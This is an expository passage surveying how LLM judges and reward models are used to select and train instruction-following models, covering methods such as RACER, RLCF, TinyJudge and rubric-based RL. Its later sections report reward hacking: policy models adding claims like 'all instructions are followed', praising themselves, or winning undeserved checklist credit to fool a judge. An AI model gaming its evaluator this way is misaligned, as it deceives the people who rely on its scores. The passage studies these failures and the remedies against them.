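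Training looks for the routing rule $\pi$ with the highest accuracy whose average cost stays within a budget:

$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le C$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the number of tokens relative to a quick verdict. Such a rule can use more tokens than intended when the instructions change. Suppose that reasoning takes 3.4 times as many tokens as a quick verdict and the router uses it for 42% of pairs. The average is then 2.0 times the tokens of a quick verdict. If the next batch of pairs needs reasoning that takes 4.7 times as many tokens, the same rule raises the average to 2.6.

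RACER guards against this by giving difficult training examples more weight. In the accuracy term, the weight of example $i$ is proportional to $e^{(\bar{r} - r_i)/\tau}$, so with τ at 1 a wrong verdict counts 2.7 times as much as a right one. In the cost term, the weight is proportional to $e^{(c_i - \bar{c})/\tau}$, which emphasises higher-cost pairs. The researchers trained routers with and without the cost weights on low-cost safety pairs, then tested them on higher-cost ones with a budget of 2. The router with the cost weights stayed within the budget but was less accurate than the one without them.

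On new pairs from the same sources as its training data, RACER was at least as accurate as reasoning on every pair and used about half the compute. On the three public benchmarks, with a budget of four times the compute of quick verdicts, its average accuracy was 72.2%, 85.8% and 90.0% with the 1.7B, 4B and 8B judges. The best of three earlier routing methods scored about 0.6 to 1.1 points lower.

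#### Confident mistakes

All three designs were tested on general judging, and no published results show how well they check separate constraints. The two that rely on the judge's confidence may do worse there, because a judge can overlook a violation and still be confident. For example, a judge comparing the two lamp notices could miss the word "affordable" and give the polished one a probability of 0.995. CAMEL would then accept that verdict without further reasoning.

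In Wu and colleagues' tests, the 8B model was confident enough to accept its quick verdict on 5,687 pairs, and 214 of those verdicts (3.8%) were wrong. They report that the rule for when to reason sent 1,459 of the 1,523 errors that reasoning could correct on to reasoning, or 95.8%. However, their comparison of quick verdicts with reasoning lists 1,803 such errors, which would put the rate nearer 81%. They leave scoring by separate criteria to future work.

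## What happens when the judgements are used to select and train

Models follow instructions better when the judge used to select or train them is more accurate about the constraints in question. A high score on a general benchmark is a good guide to how well a judge will work for best-of-N sampling, but a poor guide for training. Training also adds a risk, because a policy model that learns from one judge for hundreds of steps can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes.

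### Selecting from finished responses

Malik and colleagues checked whether *RewardBench 2* scores predict best-of-16 results. A Tulu 3 8B model wrote 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests, which covered maths, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, chat and following constraints (IFEval). Each of 113 reward models then picked one response per prompt. A reward model's average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average test score of its picks. The correlation was weaker for IFEval, whose results also had less in common with those of the other tests. A reward model that picks well in general may therefore still miss the response that follows the prompt's constraints.

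Wen and colleagues tested selection on constraints alone, using 300 new instructions from a chat platform. For each instruction, one of 16 models wrote eight responses, annotators checked every constraint, and 15 judges each picked a response. The table gives some of the 2026 results, and its last two columns show the share of constraints that the picked responses met.

| Judge | IF-RewardBench correlation (overall judgement) | Picked by overall judgement (%) | Picked by checklist (%) |
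|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.513 | 85.4 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.456 | 85.7 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.288 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 0.133 | 81.7 | – |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.129 | 81.9 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.054 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | 79.6 | 81.1 |

Judges that scored higher on the benchmarks tended to pick better responses. Of the 105 pairs of judges, *IF-RewardBench* ranks 96 in the same order as this test, and the constraint items in *RewardBench 2* rank 84 in the same order.

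The differences are small, however. Llama 3.1 8B's overall judgements on *IF-RewardBench* were unrelated to the truth, so its 79.6% is probably close to what random picks would score. The best judge scored only six points higher. Wen and colleagues don't report what a perfect judge would score, so it is unclear whether the judges missed much better responses or the eight responses were about equally good.

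All 12 prompted judges ranked responses better with a checklist on *IF-RewardBench*, but eight of them did slightly better without one on this test. Ties are a likely reason. When several responses share the top checklist score, the test averages their quality, while a full set of pairwise comparisons usually produces one winner.

### Training with a general reward model

Benchmark scores are a weaker guide to how well a reward model works in training. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models, using a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), and averaged its scores over nine tests. The model averaged 54.1 before PPO. The weakest reward models helped least, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8% to 68.5% all raised the average to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that direct preference optimization (DPO) achieved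 with the preference data used for many of the reward models.

Results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy model started from different models. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had some of the highest benchmark scores but often failed to improve the Tulu model, even though Llama Instruct and Tulu come from the same pretrained Llama and differ only in their later training. Results also fell when a reward model had learned only from Skywork pairs but PPO used prompts from the Tulu collection. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of using the published reward model.

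Public benchmarks test reward models only on responses from other models, so a reward model may do well on a benchmark and still misjudge the responses that a particular policy model writes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on pairs of responses from other models and another on pairs from the policy model itself. The first ranked 76% of the other models' pairs correctly but only 59% of the policy model's. The second ranked 63% of the other models' pairs correctly and 66% of the policy model's.

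### The spread of rewards

Razin and colleagues also argue that a reward model must do more than put responses in the right order. It must separate their scores too. They measure this with the variance of the reward $r$ over the responses that the policy model is likely to write, which equals half the average squared gap between two of them:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]$$

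Suppose one reward model gives three lamp notices 0.9, 0.3 and −0.6, and another gives them 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29. Both produce the same ranking, so they are equally accurate. But basic policy-gradient methods raise a response's probability according to how far its reward exceeds the average, and the second model's rewards are so close together that each update changes the probabilities very little. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$. If every instruction were like this one, that minimum time would be about 18 times as long with the second reward model.

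The experiments used Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. Squeezing those scores together without changing their order produced a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores had very little spread, and it raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Across seven sources of reward, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with the spread and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy model's own responses. The average of spread and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

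The negative figure comes from only seven sources, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate but ineffective, so it doesn't show that accuracy does harm. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. With the imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

Spread should matter less in GRPO, which rescales the rewards within each group, and not at all in best-of-N, where only the order counts.

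### Training on checklist scores

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* tests whether judging constraints separately gives a better training signal. Viswanathan and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), although it trains with DPO on preference pairs. They start with their 130,000 user requests and weighted checklists. The method then has five steps:

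1. The policy model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, writes two responses to each request.
2. Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct scores each response from 0 to 100 on each question. It does this 25 times, and the judge's score is the average.
3. If the 72B model is confident that code can check a question exactly, it also writes a program, which returns 0 or 100. The question's score is then the average of the program's result and the judge's score.
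4. The weighted mean over all the questions gives the response's total.
5. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question, label the response with the higher total as better, and train the policy model on these pairs for two epochs.

Suppose the judge often overlooks the word "affordable" in the polished lamp notice and gives it an average of 70 on that question. The program returns 0, so the question's score drops to 35. If the plain notice gets 95 from the judge and 100 from the program, its score is 97.5. With a gap of 62.5 on this question, the pair is likely to pass the last step even if the notices score the same on everything else, whereas a filter based only on the total could have discarded it.

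For comparison, the researchers trained the policy model on labels from two scalar reward models, ArmoRM and the first-generation Skywork model built on Gemma 2 27B. A third comparison used the same 72B judge, again with 25 scores per response, but with no checklist. In the 2025 results below, the FollowBench figure is the share of responses that met every constraint, and the AlpacaEval figure is the length-adjusted win rate in general chat.

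| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 36.2 |
| Skywork 27B | 76.4 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 38.1 |
| 72B judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 33.4 |
| RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 37.1 |

(The paper prints an IFEval average of 76.0 for Skywork, but its four scores average 76.4.)

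RLCF was the only method that improved all four results. The 72B judge without a checklist made the policy model worse on every test, so the judge's size can't explain RLCF's success. The programs can't fully explain it either, since RLCF reached 73.8% on FollowBench without them and 73.6% with programs alone.

Skywork beat checklist scoring on RewardBench, with 89.9% against 80.7% on hard chat and 98.1% against 88.5% on reasoning, and it gave the best AlpacaEval result. However, it lowered the policy model's FollowBench score. On FollowBench's content constraints, the policy model's score fell from 60.0% to 52.8% with Skywork's labels and rose to 66.4% with RLCF.

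However, RewardBench and AlpacaEval mostly measure general quality. The same Skywork model scored only 40.3% on the constraint items in *RewardBench 2*. The policy model improved at what the reward model could judge well.

The paper's title claims more than this comparison can show, because the comparison left out the much more accurate Skywork-Reward-V2. The gain on IFEval is only 1.3 points, which could be noise. When training started from the pretrained Qwen 2.5 7B instead of the instruction-tuned version, RLCF reached 51.7% on FollowBench, less than the 55.8% from ordinary fine-tuning on chat data.

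Scoring is also slow. With 25 scores per question, it took 92 hours on eight H100 GPUs, while the DPO training took about three hours. Using five scores per question cut the scoring time to 40 hours and worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent, particularly for constraints on content and situation.

### LLM judges as rewards for soft constraints

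RLCF's judge labels a fixed set of pairs once, but in reinforcement learning the policy model keeps adapting to the judge's verdicts. *TinyJudge* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful such verdicts are on soft constraints by training Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with GRPO on the 22,000 instructions from VerIF. Programs checked the hard constraints, and Qwen3 32B judged the soft ones. Of the five tests, CFBench and FollowBench contain both kinds of constraint, while IFEval and the other two contain only hard ones.

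| Constraints used in training | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 72.5 | 44 | 61.4 | 51.6 |
| Hard only | 80.8 | 49 | 69.0 | 57.9 |
| Soft only | 77.8 | 47 | 68.7 | 55.2 |
| Both | 78.4 | 51 | 69.1 | 57.3 |

Training on soft constraints alone gave the lowest average of the three methods, as it did with three other base models. Zeng and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are currently unreliable as rewards. But soft-only training still improved the average by 3.6 points and nearly matched hard-only training on FollowBench. Training on both hard and soft constraints gave the best score on each of the two mixed tests.

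They also found that the soft-only run received higher rewards during training than the hard-only run but did worse on the tests, and they attribute this gap to the policy model exploiting the judge. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the two runs were rewarded for meeting different constraints, and the soft ones may have been easier to meet.

The judge, Qwen3 32B, made many mistakes. Measured against expert labels, its precision on soft constraints was 74.5% when it checked them all at once and 83.5% when it checked them one at a time. Programs that checked hard constraints had a precision of 96.0%.

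#### More precise judges, more obedient models

Zeng and colleagues' solution, TinyJudge, uses three very small judges, each trained on Gemini 3 Pro's verdicts for one kind of soft constraint: style, structure or meaning. The researchers chose these three kinds because training on any one of them had improved CFBench scores more than training on the other kinds. With three 0.6-billion-parameter judges as the reward, the policy model's average over the five tests rose to 61.5%, compared with 57.3% when Qwen3 32B judged the same kinds. A hundred training steps took 8.1 hours instead of 23.4.

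The paper also measures the precision of several other judges and trains the same policy model with each. Comparing the results gives unusually direct evidence on whether a judge's accuracy matters for training.

| Judge | Precision on soft constraints (%) | Policy model's average on IFEval and CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| One 1.7B judge for every constraint | 69.9 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 74.2 | 62.9 |
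| One 4B judge for every constraint | 75.1 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3 32B, prompted | 79.5 | 64.2 |
| One 1.7B judge for the three kinds | 82.0 | 65.5 |
| Three 0.6B judges | 85.2 | 68.4 |
| One 4B judge for the three kinds | 86.5 | 66.8 |
| Three 1.7B judges | 87.8 | 67.4 |
| Three 4B judges | 91.3 | 68.8 |

In 34 of the 36 pairs of judges, the more precise judge produced the policy model that followed instructions better. Precision was measured against labels from Gemini 3 Pro, which was also the teacher model for the small judges, so the figures are biased in their favour over the two prompted models. This bias can't explain the policy models' gains on IFEval, because programs score that test.

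This link is much closer than the one Malik and colleagues found with PPO, probably because these precision figures cover the same kinds of constraint that the judges scored in training, whereas a *RewardBench 2* average also includes safety, maths and factual accuracy.

### An all-or-nothing reward from a trained judge

He and colleagues at Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick on instructions written by people. A fine-tuned copy of the model wrote the checklists, and the judge they had trained on experts' verdicts checked the responses. A response received the reward only if it met every item on its checklist. The 2025 results below show the share of responses that met every constraint in each of the three *AdvancedIF* categories.

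| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *AdvancedIF*, single requests | 60.7 | 66.4 |
| *AdvancedIF*, several turns | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| *AdvancedIF*, system prompts | 42.4 | 51.5 |
| MultiChallenge (several turns) | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| IFEval | 89.9 | 90.0 |

*AdvancedIF* and MultiChallenge were graded by o3-mini, which was not the judge used in training. A policy model that had only learned to fool its training judge would gain less when graded by a different one. He and colleagues report that the untrained judge was easier to exploit, but they give no scores for a policy model trained with it. Their results therefore show that the training method works as a whole, but not how much the judge's extra accuracy contributed.

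The 2026 recipe in *Rufus-Air* uses the same kind of reward. By Razin and colleagues' argument, such a reward should work when the policy model's responses to a prompt include both successes and failures. If the model fully obeys an instruction in half its attempts, a group of eight responses will almost always contain both. If it succeeds only 2% of the time, all eight will fail in 85% of groups, and the model will learn nothing from those groups under GRPO. Maverick met every constraint in about half of the *AdvancedIF* cases before training, so the strict reward suited it. A weaker model might need partial credit at first.

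### How policy models exploit lenient judges

In early runs by He and colleagues, the policy model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. The judge gave credit for these remarks, so training reinforced them.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the damage from reward hacking by giving a judge known flaws. They trained Qwen3 4B on the VerIF instructions, with Qwen3.5 27B as the judge, and added 0.5 to a response's score whenever it had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. They also recorded the original score to see when the two diverged. They then used IFBench, a test of hard constraints, to measure how well each policy model followed instructions.

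| Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which exploitation began | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 31.7 |
| None (after training) | – | 33.3 |
| Certain words | 116 | 27.3 |
| A certain format | 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |

Training with a judge that had any of these three flaws left the model worse at following instructions than before. The bonus was large and artificial, so real judges may not cause drops of the same size. The model never learned to exploit a fourth flaw, a bonus for phrases of blessing, perhaps because it hardly ever wrote such phrases in response to these instructions.

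The policy model began exploiting a rewarded feature earliest when that feature already tended to appear in good responses. Early in training, the rewarded words were slightly more common in successful responses than in failed ones, so ordinary learning made them more frequent. Self-praise was more common in failed responses, and the model took four times as long to start exploiting it.

The problem could have gone unnoticed on a general chat test. On Arena-Hard, where an LLM judges the responses, the model that learned to praise itself scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus, but it scored almost ten points lower than that model on hard constraints.

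#### Mistakes that judges make without added flaws

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies judges' natural mistakes on medical and scientific questions. The Scale AI researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps, they took the checklist items that the judge had newly marked as met and counted how many a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected.

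With the weak judge, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. By the end, therefore, most of the new credit the policy model earned was undeserved. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

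The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a requirement. In 35%, it gave credit for something the response did not say, and in 29% it accepted a loose match. For example, if an instruction says to state the price, a judge might accept "a price to suit any budget". Judges could probably make all three mistakes when checking constraints on a text's content, but the study did not test instruction-following.

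A stronger judge also can't correct a checklist with gaps. Even with gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, strong judges that used the checklist preferred the trained model's responses, while strong judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. In a simple example from *RubricArmor* (2026), the model-written checklist covers only a country's capital, so a response that names the capital correctly but adds a false statement still earns full reward.

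#### Tested remedies

He and colleagues added two questions to every checklist. One is whether the response is free of oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other is whether it is complete, with no cut-off last sentence. They report that this stopped the exploitation they had seen, but they give examples rather than rates. Adding questions also only works against tricks that the developers have already noticed.

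*Rubric Dropout* (2026) takes a more general approach. At each training step, a program removes a random part of each checklist from the reward, so the policy model can't rely on the same items every time. In tests on medical and scientific questions, with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this raised a stronger judge's scores by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. Removing 30% to 50% of the items worked best. No one has shown that the method helps with explicit constraints, where removing an item lets the policy model break that constraint for one step without losing reward.

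Developers can also stop training before exploitation outweighs learning. They can't identify that point from the reward itself, because in the Scale AI experiments the training judge's scores kept rising until the end or nearly so. The researchers instead had the policy model write responses with the checklist in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to the same text fell when the checklist was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to satisfy the checklist. In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores and was smallest within 100 steps of their peak, so developers could use it to decide when to stop without calling an outside judge.
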